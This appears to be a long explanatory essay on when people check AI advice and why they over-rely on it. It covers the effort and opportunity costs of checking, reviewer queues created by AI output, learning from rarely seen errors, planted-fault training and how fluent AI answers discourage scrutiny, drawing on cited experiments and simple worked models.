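On the small maze, the user does the work with or without an explanation, so the explanation prevents no errors. On the large maze, a user who sees only the answer accepts it. A highlighted route makes checking worthwhile. Written directions don't, even though following them takes less effort than solving the maze. To be worthwhile, checking must therefore take less effort than solving the maze, and that effort must also be less than what the user expects to gain by not simply accepting the answer.

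Higher stakes can make the explanation matter less. If a right answer is worth 30, accepting is worth 24, and any method that takes less than 6 units of effort is worthwhile. The user would then solve even the large maze unaided. A highlighted route would still save effort, but it would no longer reduce overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier research because they didn't make the AI's answers much easier to check. In one study, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI system's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation gave them a list of ingredients whose calories they also had to estimate. This account is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact and didn't measure effort in those studies.

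Small changes in the time and effort needed to get an AI answer may also affect how much people rely on AI. In *Cognitive Offloading in the Age of AI*, Thum and Papenmeier (2025) had 198 people solve arithmetic problems with the option of using a simulated AI chatbot. People relied on it more when it typed faster, and those with better maths skills relied on it less. Both results fit the idea that people compare the time and effort of using the chatbot with that of solving the problem themselves, although a fast reply might also make a chatbot seem more competent.

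### From mazes to prose

The maze experiments tested a kind of explanation that written advice rarely provides. A highlighted route is a complete proof that anyone can check without special knowledge, and a single crossed wall refutes it. The norovirus draft had no visible error, and the evidence that its advice was wrong was in the chart and in the doctor's knowledge of the test. A language model can also give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer, whereas the simulated system's explanation was faulty whenever its answer was wrong.

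Written advice can still include something like a highlighted route. If the draft reply had shown the line of the chart that named the test, a doctor could have checked the reply against it at a glance. A paragraph defending the three-week wait would have been more like the written directions, because the doctor would have had to read it and then relate it to the case.

Before their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on prose in two preregistered studies. People answered questions about Wikipedia text, with the answer highlighted in either one paragraph or five. The effects didn't look large, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy, since many participants reported skimming or searching for the relevant words. These studies are a reason not to assume that the maze results carry over to prose, although studies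 that end early can't show that highlighting has no effect there.

On one task in later work, using a language model's answer was harder than solving the problem without it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to construct an argument with the same logical structure as one about rain, sun and rainbows. Some had help from GPT-4o, which tended to give long replies in logical notation. People predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone. They spent far more time on the reply than on writing the prompt. This was one task with a model that newer ones have since replaced, and the experiment didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

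### Expected effort and actual effort

The logic problem also illustrates a difficulty for any cost-benefit account, because users must decide whether to check before they know how much effort it will take. They have to act on the effort they expect. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what people expected from AI help with what they got, in three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were short, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarizing a paragraph, and the AI system was again GPT-4o.

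In the second study, 600 people made predictions and 1,001 did the tasks, with some people in both groups. The researchers randomly assigned those who did the tasks to work alone or with AI.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone (1–7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
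| Effort with AI (1–7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The measured time saving could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), and on the easier versions of the tasks AI made people about 10 seconds slower. People judged their own speed well but expected AI to be much faster than it was. They correctly predicted how little effort the task would take with AI but overestimated the effort of working alone.

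Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the separate experiment that included the logic problem. The 401 people who made predictions expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but AI did not reliably change overall times for the 836 who did the tasks. It did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale. The two projects are not fully independent, because much the same team ran both with similar tasks.

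*The efficiency-gain illusion* describes much of this AI use as inefficient. Under EVC theory, some of it may be a good choice, because effort matters as well as time. A person who takes 90 seconds on a task with or without AI, but finds it less tiring with AI, has gained something. However, in the first study, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who chose not to. They may have turned to AI when they found a task hard, so the random assignment in the second study gives a better estimate of how AI affects effort.

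Neither paper measured whether people checked AI advice. Applying their results to checking requires assuming that people who overestimate the effort of thinking for themselves also overestimate the effort of checking, which involves much of the same thinking. In the checking model, with p = 0.10, L = 10 and k = 1, suppose the true cost of effort is 0.25 but a user believes it is 0.5. The user plans 0.69 units of effort instead of 1.39, which would catch half the errors instead of three quarters. While checking, that user may notice that it is easier than expected and continue. A user who believes the cost is 1 or more never starts checking, so cannot learn that it is easier than expected.

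Misjudging time could reduce checking in another way. In the second study, writing prompts took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task. Someone who had set aside only the predicted time would have none left to read the answer, let alone check it.

This is consistent with EVC theory, which allows people to act on mistaken expectations. But it adds to the risk of circularity, because a researcher can always claim that a doctor who skipped an easy check expected it to be hard. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask doctors, before they decide, how much effort they expect checking to take, and measure the actual effort separately. The theory predicts that where the two differ, expected effort will explain doctors' decisions better than actual effort, and that correcting an overestimate will lead to more checking.

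Experience does not necessarily correct the estimate. In the third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, by Yu and colleagues, 592 people began by doing two tasks alone, doing two tasks with AI, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with or without AI, as they chose. People who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone had no detectable effect compared with the questionnaire, so the gap seems to come from having used AI. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI for the easy tasks took about 7 seconds longer.

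Using AI earlier may have changed how much time people believed it saved, which may have led them to use it again. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have continued with the method they started with. People made these choices immediately after the first tasks, so the study can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

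## Checking when other work is waiting

A doctor may know that checking a draft would take only two minutes and still skip the check because six other patients are waiting for replies. The opportunity cost of the check is the value of whatever else the doctor could have done in that time. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argued in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that opportunity costs explain why thinking feels effortful.

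On their account, the feeling of effort is how a person experiences the comparison between the current task and the next-best use of the same mental processes. This feeling leads the person to put less into the task, and performance gets worse for that reason, not because a mental resource has run out.

Things other than work can also compete with a task. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) includes daydreaming, planning lunch and worrying about money. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity over a simulated workday, reports that Kurzban and colleagues also use daydreaming to explain why people give up more when they do a harder task, because someone can daydream a little during an easy task but hardly at all during a hard one.

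### When there is nothing better to do

In the EVC equation, the cost of control depends on the control signal, not on the person's situation. An opportunity cost changes with the situation, so the two accounts seem to imply different costs of control for a doctor with patients waiting.

Both accounts predict that the doctor will check less when other work is waiting. In EVC theory, people compare all the control signals available to them and count future rewards, so their decision already includes the value of the waiting work. Evidence that busy people check less therefore can't show which account is right.

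A better test is a person with nothing else to do, such as a radiologist on a quiet night shift with one AI report to check, no other work and no phone. If people avoid effort only because it keeps them from doing other things, the radiologist would give up almost nothing by checking thoroughly, and should do so even if an error is unlikely. If people avoid effort for its own sake, the radiologist might still skim.

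The opportunity-cost account is hard to test because daydreaming is always available. If the radiologist skims, a defender of the account can reply that the daydream must have been valuable. A researcher could measure how much money people give up to avoid a demanding task as the alternative is made duller. An amount that fell towards zero would favour the opportunity-cost account, while one that levelled off well above zero would suggest that some of the cost is intrinsic.

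Boureau and colleagues accept that thinking has intrinsic costs, such as the energy that neurons use, but repeat the economists' adage that all costs are ultimately opportunity costs, since energy used for one thing is unavailable for another. If opportunity cost is defined this broadly, the disagreement over whether the costs of thinking are intrinsic or opportunity costs is partly about words. The remaining practical question is how much the cost of checking changes when the alternatives change.

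### Do rewards elsewhere reduce effort?

Nobody can list everything they might otherwise be doing. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain uses a shortcut, treating the average reward a person has been earning per unit of time as the price of time. If a reviewer's work has lately been worth 2 a minute, to take an illustrative figure, a three-minute check has to be worth more than 6. They summarize the decision like this:

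net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is roughly how much better a carefully chosen action is than a random one, so it is closely related to efficacy. The shortcut leaves out later benefits, so it would undervalue a check that teaches the user how reliable an AI system is. It also treats attention as all or nothing, whereas a person can check a draft lightly or thoroughly.

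Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested whether people try less hard when time is worth more. Online participants had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could. Before each trial they saw how much a right answer would earn, which drifted between 1 and 100 cents. The researchers compared periods when a person had recently earned a lot per second with periods when they had earned little.

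| Task | People | When recent earnings were high |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two squares contains more dots | 32 | Faster and less accurate |
| Respond to a circle's colour and ignore its position | 50 | Faster, with more mistakes when colour and position clashed |
| Switch between judging colour and judging pattern | 33 | Faster, with more mistakes, especially after a switch |

The effects were small. In the dots task, a rise of one standard deviation in the reward rate lowered the odds of a right answer by about 13% and made people about 4 milliseconds faster. Hurrying alone did not explain the mistakes, since people in the second task were less accurate even after the researchers accounted for speed, and in the third, taking longer didn't appear to improve accuracy. Otto and Daw tentatively suggest that people may respond to a high reward rate by reflex, even where rushing gains them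 nothing.

The amount on offer for the current trial had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy, although EVC theory predicts more effort when more is at stake. This casts doubt on the interpretation above, because if participants were ignoring the amounts, they are very unlikely to have kept a running average of them.

Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), including Otto and Daw, ran a preregistered replication of the second task in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history on cognitive effort allocation*. The 68 participants again made more mistakes on clashing trials when recent earnings were high, though they were no faster. How often a person had recently been right, regardless of the money, predicted mistakes much better than recent earnings did. Once the researchers had included it, the size of the earnings did not improve the prediction.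 The same pattern appeared in practice trials that offered no money.

Spronkers and colleagues think people may have monitored their own performance, easing off when it was good and trying harder after too many mistakes. The analysis was exploratory, and they note that it doesn't refute the opportunity-cost account, since the amounts may not have been salient enough to affect anyone. But it removes much of the support the original experiments seemed to give that account.

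Boureau and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people divided their time between a demanding task that paid and an easy one that did not, and responded to changes in the wage much as labour supply theory predicts. The easy task was a real alternative, but changing the wage alters the payoff of the demanding task, not the value of the easy one. The claim that people economize on effort is therefore better supported than the claim that a better alternative makes the same task feel more effortful.

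### A queue in the checking model

The checking model needs only one more term to include waiting work. Let w be the value of the other work that each unit of checking displaces. Then

EVC(s) = pL(1 − e^(−ks)) − (c + w)s

and the best effort is ln(kpL/(c + w))/k, or zero if c + w is at least kpL. The table uses the earlier illustrative values, with p = 0.10, L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Value of waiting work (w) | Best effort | Share of errors caught | Recommendations that are wrong and uncaught |
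|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

When a queue lowers the expected value of checking by an extra 0.5 per unit of effort (w = 0.5), uncaught errors triple, even though the AI system, the stakes and the reviewer's skill are unchanged. Checking stops altogether once w reaches 0.75. Reducing or stopping checks in this way is the best the reviewer can do given the queue. A reviewer who kept checking as hard as before at w = 0.5 would be worse off by 0.29 per recommendation than one who didn't check at all.

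Tripling the loss from an uncaught error, from 10 to 30, would bring the share of errors caught back to 75% with that queue. Tripling k would do the same with only a third of the original effort. An institution that can't shorten the queue may therefore gain more by making errors easier to find than by raising the penalty for missing them.

The size of w depends on how much the reviewer cares about the waiting work. A freelancer paid per draft loses money with every minute spent checking. A salaried employee who goes home at five regardless of what is left in the queue may lose very little, unless a manager watches the backlog or the people waiting complain.

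### Deadlines

A queue makes each minute more valuable because other work could fill it, whereas a deadline limits the total time available. Otto and Daw cite earlier experiments in which people who were short of time used strategies that needed less information. Under the theory, whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI depends on what they would have done without it.

When other work is waiting, someone who would otherwise have solved the problem alone will probably rely on AI more. In the earlier accept-or-solve example, the user should accept answers from a system that is right at least 75% of the time. If a deadline makes working alone three times as burdensome, that threshold falls to 55%. The deadline won't change how much someone relies on AI if they already accept every answer. Time pressure could even reduce reliance when the AI's answer is long, because a person may save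 time by going with their first thought instead of reading it.

An experiment in which time pressure left average reliance unchanged would therefore not refute the theory. The researcher would also need to know how hard each person checked when they had plenty of time, and whether reading the advice was quicker than working without it. The image-sorting experiment by Holstein and colleagues had the same time limit for every group, so its results can't show what effect the limit had.

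More reliance under pressure is not always harmful either, since rushing can make a person less accurate than the AI system.

### When AI creates the queue

AI can save a worker time, leaving more for checking. It can also let people produce more, and someone then has to review the extra work. Suppose that a reviewer has just enough time to give each of 100 drafts the 1.39 units of effort that would be best without a queue. With the values above, 2.5 errors get through. If AI doubles the number of drafts and the reviewer's time stays the same, each draft gets half the effort, and the reviewer catches only half the errors. Ten errors now get through, four times as many. If the drafts were also half as likely to be wrong, five errors would get through, still twice the original 2.5.

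He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where output roughly doubled. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

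| | Before the goal | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and gave the extra pull requests whatever time was left.

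Other explanations are possible. A reviewer who knows that an AI system has already examined the code may expect a second look to find little, which lowers the expected efficacy of checking, apart from any lack of time. Late in the study, the company also began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review resulted from a management decision. Approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment.

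Reviewers don't seem to have checked code less carefully because AI had written it. After the goal was set, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, although a pull request can spend most of that time waiting.

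He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly collapsed. The proportion of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the proportion that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than expected from how busy they were. If reviewers had been approving a lot of obviously broken code, reverts would probably have become more common.

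These figures can't show that scrutiny was as good as before. The merge rate depends on the reviewers' decisions, so it would stay high whether the code was sound or the reviewers had stopped looking for faults. Reverts count only the problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. They miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. People who read less of the code may also notice fewer problems. The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests per developer increased by a factor of about 1.8.

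It is also possible that less human review did no harm, because the code had improved or the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. To find out, the company could plant known faults in a sample of pull requests and record how many the reviewers find with short queues and with long ones.

Code can escape scrutiny for reasons other than a busy reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the reverse was true of code that people wrote without AI. A shortage of reviewers' time could explain the lack of review overall, but not why outsiders' code got the least, since core members presumably have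 more reason to doubt it.

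## Learning what checking is worth when errors are rarely seen

To decide how hard to check, a reviewer needs some idea of how often the AI system is wrong, how well they can find its errors and how much effort checking takes. A published accuracy figure helps only with the first. Reviewers have to learn the rest from experience, which can mislead them because most checks find nothing and many accepted errors are never discovered.

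### Learned value of control

In *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues propose that people learn to predict the value of concentrating instead of calculating it each time. In their "learned value of control" model, each feature of a situation has a weight, which depends on how worthwhile concentrating has been when that feature was present. A doctor might learn in this way that drafts about drug doses are worth reading closely and drafts about appointments aren't.

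The model reproduced the results of five laboratory experiments. One, by Bugg and colleagues, used animal pictures with names printed over them, much like those in the card-deck experiments. For some species, the name usually clashed with the picture. People later handled clashing names better on new pictures of those species, so they had learned about the species, not just the particular images.

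A simpler rule for learning from experience is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate of a check's value, r is what the latest check yielded, and the arrow means "becomes". The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Lieder and colleagues tested a version of this rule as a rival to their own model, which uses Bayesian statistics and tracks how uncertain each weight is. The simple rule fitted the experiments less well, but it makes the effect of a run of fruitless checks easy to see.

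Grahek, Frömer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning when effort matters*, found that people learn about efficacy in much the same way. Forty people did a Stroop task. After each answer they saw whether they had earned 50 cents, and whether their performance or a random draw had decided the outcome. The chance that performance counted drifted between 10% and 90%. Every few trials, participants estimated how much their rewards depended on their performance. These estimates moved towards the latest feedback as the simple rule predicts, except that many people learned at a different rate when performance had decided the outcome than when the draw had.

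It is less clear whether the participants then adjusted their effort. They tended to answer faster when they thought performance counted more, but the evidence was weak. In a second experiment, 51 people became faster and more accurate, but the researchers had excluded 19 others whose estimates barely responded to feedback, so this result describes people who were evidently learning. Participants in both experiments also found out after every round whether their performance had mattered, while someone who reviews AI advice rarely gets such clear feedback.

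### Twenty checks that find nothing

Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors. Then one check in 25 finds an error, and there is a 44% chance that 20 checks in a row find none. If α is 0.1 and each fruitless check counts as r = 0, those 20 checks reduce the learned value of checking to 12% of its starting level.

That can be enough to make someone stop checking. Suppose catching an error is worth 10 and a check takes effort worth 0.2. A check is then worth 0.4 on average, twice the effort it takes. A user who starts with the correct estimate of 0.4, and stops checking once that estimate falls below 0.2, will stop after seven checks that find no errors. The table shows how this number depends on the learning rate.

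| Learning rate (α) | Value left after 20 fruitless checks | Fruitless checks before the user stops | Chance that the first checks are all fruitless for that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 7 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 14 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 35 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 69 | 6% |

Catching an error early only postpones the problem. With α at 0.1, catching one on the first check raises the estimate from 0.4 to 1.36, but 19 fruitless checks then bring it below 0.2, and there is a 46% chance that the next 19 find nothing. A long enough run of fruitless checks will eventually occur. Only a check can change the estimate, so a user who follows this rule strictly never resumes checking after stopping. Learning more slowly helps, but the user then takes longer to notice if the AI system gets worse.

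People who weigh their whole record would be less easily discouraged. Someone who had found four errors in 100 checks would, after 20 more fruitless checks, have found four in 120. Their estimate would fall to 83% of its earlier level, not 12%. The learned value of control model behaves more like this person than like the simple rule. It also chooses partly at random among plausible values, so it would occasionally try a check that it expected to be a waste of effort. This model fitted people's behaviour better in the laboratory, so the fall to 12% may be too pessimistic for experienced reviewers, though new users have no such record to draw on.

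### Errors that look like successes

Checks that find no error still give accurate information about most recommendations, while accepting advice without checking often gives none. Researchers call feedback "censored" when a person's own choices determine which outcomes they see.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user checks it | Finds nothing | Usually finds the error |
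| The user accepts it unchecked | Notices nothing | Notices nothing, unless the harm comes back to them |

Suppose a doctor accepts a faulty draft and the harm appears months later or in another department. The draft seems to the doctor to have worked, so the doctor lowers their estimate of how likely drafts are to contain errors and checks the next one less carefully or not at all. This makes the doctor less likely to find an error that would correct the estimate. A doctor who stops checking learns only about errors serious or obvious enough for someone to complain.

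If 5% of recommendations are wrong but only one accepted error in ten comes to light, the system seems to be wrong 0.5% of the time. With the earlier illustrative values, a user who believed that figure wouldn't check at all. The learned value of control model also predicts that people will exert less control when an easier response turns out better than expected, which is how accepting a wrong recommendation looks to the user when it causes no visible trouble.

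Censored feedback can lead to the opposite mistake too. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) ask in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* whether someone supervising a machine can tell if its recommendations are better than their own. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy, which usually reveals whether the patient has the disease. A doctor who decides against one may never find out. Because so much is at stake, the doctor concentrates on the best choice for this patient, not on testing the machine. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account of the research from the authors' business school, ESMT Berlin, points out that people may keep overruling an algorithm because their work prevents them from learning that it is better, not because they are prejudiced against it.

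Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a related problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. People who repeat what seems to work and avoid what doesn't will correct their overestimates, because they keep trying those options, but not their underestimates. A reviewer who underrates checking, for example, stops doing it and so never learns that it is worth more. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who only do less of whatever seems worse. A doctor who cuts back from checking every draft to checking one in ten is therefore still at risk of underrating checking, because she has fewer chances to correct an underestimate.

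### Missing what seldom appears

Someone who keeps looking for errors may still miss them because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for particular objects in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of suitcases. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

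In the checking model, even a person who knows the exact error probability catches a smaller share of errors when they are rarer, so people could miss rare errors without faulty learning. A researcher could test whether faulty learning contributes by telling some reviewers the true error rate. If they caught more errors than reviewers who had to learn it, mistaken estimates would be part of the problem.

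Some evidence suggests that the difficulty persists when people have a computer aid. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that non-specialists searching mammograms were more likely to miss a cancer when cancers were rare. Prompts from software could also lead people to overlook cancers that the software hadn't marked. Extending this to written advice is an inference, because a missing sentence in a draft reply isn't a visual target and the reader may not know what to look for.

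### When one error puts people off

From the discussion so far, people seem likely to trust an AI system too much because they rarely see it fail. Other research finds that people abandon good advice after seeing the adviser make a mistake. They may do this even when following an algorithm would improve their decisions on average. *Metacognitive Bandits*, by Kumar, Patel and colleagues, describes this tendency, known as algorithm aversion, and cites 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

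In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, rated their confidence, and could then ask for a simulated AI system's answer. They could learn how accurate the system was only by asking. The system was right 81% of the time, while their first answers were right 69% of the time, yet they asked less often as the session went on, and some stopped asking after a few trials.

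Kumar and colleagues argue that sensible learners could behave this way. In their model, a person compares the AI system's likely accuracy with their own, taking into account a small penalty for asking. If the system happens to give a few wrong answers early on, the person may underestimate it, stop asking, and so never see evidence that it is better. This is the hot stove effect again, applied to asking for advice rather than checking it. The model reproduced the general pattern of the results, but this doesn't establish that the participants reasoned this way.

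Whether people abandon advice after a visible error should depend partly on how well they think they would do without it. Suppose a user believes an AI system is right 95% of the time and updates that belief by the simple rule, with α at 0.1. One visible error lowers it to 85.5%. A user who expects to be right 90% of the time alone will now stop using the system, while one who expects to be right 80% of the time will keep using it. If the second user can also check the advice, the best amount of effort to spend on checking rises from 0.69 to 1.76 units, with the same values as before. By checking, this user finds that most later recommendations are right, and their confidence recovers. The first user no longer sees the system's answers, so their confidence stays low.

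The timing of an error may also matter. Someone who uses the whole record should react more strongly to one error in the first five recommendations than to one error in the first hundred. Under the simple rule, only the estimate just before the error matters, regardless of how many recommendations it is based on. An experiment could distinguish these two ways of learning by showing people the same error early or late and recording whether they check more, stop using the system or carry on as before.

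An adviser can also lose people's attention without making any mistakes. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) simulates users whose engagement falls by 30% each time an AI system advises them to do what they would have done anyway. Five such pieces of advice in a row reduce engagement to 17% of its starting level. Users made correct decisions 91% of the time when the system gave advice only when it predicted the advice would be useful, compared with 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The simulated system is always right, and the researchers assumed the loss of engagement rather than measuring it in real users. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to disregard an adviser.

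### Learning from colleagues

One person often makes too few checks to learn from, but a team can make enough. If 20 reviewers each make 20 checks under the conditions above, about nine of them will find no errors. Together they will find about 16 errors in 400 checks, which is enough to show them that checking has some value, but only if they share their results.

Colleagues can also make things worse, at least in a simulation. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 users who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or check it. They learned whether an answer was correct only by checking it. Accepting it unchecked gave them a weaker and more favorable signal.

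When these users learned from one another's experiences, their opinions of the AI system became more alike, but the average level of overreliance hardly changed. In another version, users found accepting answers unchecked more attractive in itself when they saw others do it. As Biswas strengthened this influence, the share of tasks on which users checked fell from 29% to 0.2%. The tasks were hard and the AI system was poor, so checking was especially valuable.

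Biswas then compared three remedies in a population where the influence was fairly strong. Loss here means how much worse off users were than if they had always made the best choice.

| | Tasks on which users checked | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Let users see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken the influence of unchecked use | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking easier | 12% | 0.24 |

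The first remedy's success depends much on the simulation's settings. Biswas made seeing others check more than three times as influential as seeing others accept, and the remedy worked only partially when that influence was weaker. The simulation also assumes that people copy colleagues who check. They might instead leave the checking to those colleagues, like the marketing worker in the survey by Lee and colleagues. An experiment with real teams would have to establish which response is more common before anyone relied on the ranking in the table.

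### Making errors visible

The most direct remedy for censored feedback is to tell users whether the advice they accepted turned out to be right. A hospital could pick 40 replies that a doctor had sent without changes and have a colleague examine them. If 5% of such replies were wrong, the colleague would find two errors on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. The doctor would learn about mistakes they would otherwise have counted as successes.

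A late report may have only a brief effect. In the first experiment by Grahek and colleagues, the most recent trial influenced people's estimates most, and the influence of earlier feedback faded over about five trials. The doctor would weigh a monthly report against hundreds of drafts that had since seemed fine. The report might help more if it identified the kind of draft that had gone wrong. According to the learned value of control account, the doctor could then become more careful with similar drafts without distrusting every draft.

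Failure training gives people experience of an aid's mistakes before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), where 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with help from an automated adviser. Those who had experienced failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although they still ran some risk of following bad advice. The experiment was small and the adviser was not a language model. The simple rule suggests that the benefit will fade after a long run of correct advice, so people may need to repeat the training. Trainers should show the system's successes in realistic proportion, because seeing only failures could teach people to abandon it.

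Planted errors keep giving reviewers experience of errors as they work. Airport security similarly uses software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Suppose an organisation plants enough faults to raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 10%. If reviewers still have an 80% chance of catching each one, 8% of checks now find a fault, and the chance of 20 fruitless checks in a row falls from 44% to 19%. The organisation can also tell reviewers which planted faults they missed, which it can't do with real errors that nobody has found.

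The software must remove every planted fault before it reaches a patient or customer, and reviewers have to work on faults that would not otherwise exist. Reviewers should also know that faults are planted, or they may conclude that the AI system is worse than it is. But they may then not see finding a planted fault as a real success, so the organisation may have to reward them for it.

Planted faults can also teach the wrong lesson. If they are mostly spelling mistakes, reviewers may get good at finding those but miss omissions. Reviewers could also learn to scrutinize drafts where a check isn't worth the effort. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*. Participants learned that certain colours, and separately certain words, signalled that they should name the print colour. When both signals appeared together,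 the rewarded response was to read the word, but participants often still named the colour, which was harder and earned them less.

A trial of planted errors should therefore count the real errors that reviewers catch, not the planted ones. Two groups could review the same recommendations, with planted errors added for only one group. Independent experts would establish which of the original recommendations were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, a thousand recommendations would contain about 50 real errors. The trial should also record how many correct recommendations each group rejects, since reviewers who expect errors may see them in correct recommendations.

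## Fluent output as a cue that checking is unnecessary

A reviewer who has rarely seen an AI system fail can still look for signs of an error in its recommendation, but something has to prompt them to look. In the Stroop task, the conflict between a word's meaning and its ink color prompts people to concentrate. A well-written AI answer may not produce a similar conflict. The norovirus draft was plausible, so a doctor reading it quickly might have kept a low estimate of the error probability p and seen no reason to check.

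### Ease of reading and the feeling of rightness

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand, so it depends on the reader as well as the writing. Under the fluency scoring instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), a dense scientific abstract counts as fully fluent if it is grammatical and coherent, even though most people would find it hard to read. A false sentence also counts as fluent if it reads smoothly.

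Clarity, stated confidence and length are separate properties of an answer. Clarity makes the claims and reasoning easier to follow, which can make a mistake easier to spot. A clumsy sentence can still express confidence with the words "I am sure", and a long answer can impress people even if it is tedious to read. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) lists tone, fluency and length separately among the surface features that people take as signs of expertise. AI answers often combine these features, so researchers running an experiment can easily attribute the effect of one to another.

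Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) cites this experiment and a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer to support the general claim that people treat ease of processing as a sign of truth.

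People also have a sense of whether their own answer is right, which Thompson and colleagues call the feeling of rightness. In experiments published in 2011, they asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt right, people spent less time reconsidering and changed their minds less often. Answers that came quickly tended to feel more right. An AI answer might feel right because it is easy to follow, but this is an inference, since the participants judged answers they had thought of themselves.

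### What experiments with language models have tested

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with AI answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The models, since replaced by newer ones, got 50% to 63% of the questions right.

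With ordinary explanations, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a model's confidence would be higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates would be higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the answers the same but varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. This is good evidence that presentation alone can lower a user's estimate of p. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because a longer explanation also offers more reasons and may seem more thorough. The experiment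 also did not measure whether people would have checked the answers.

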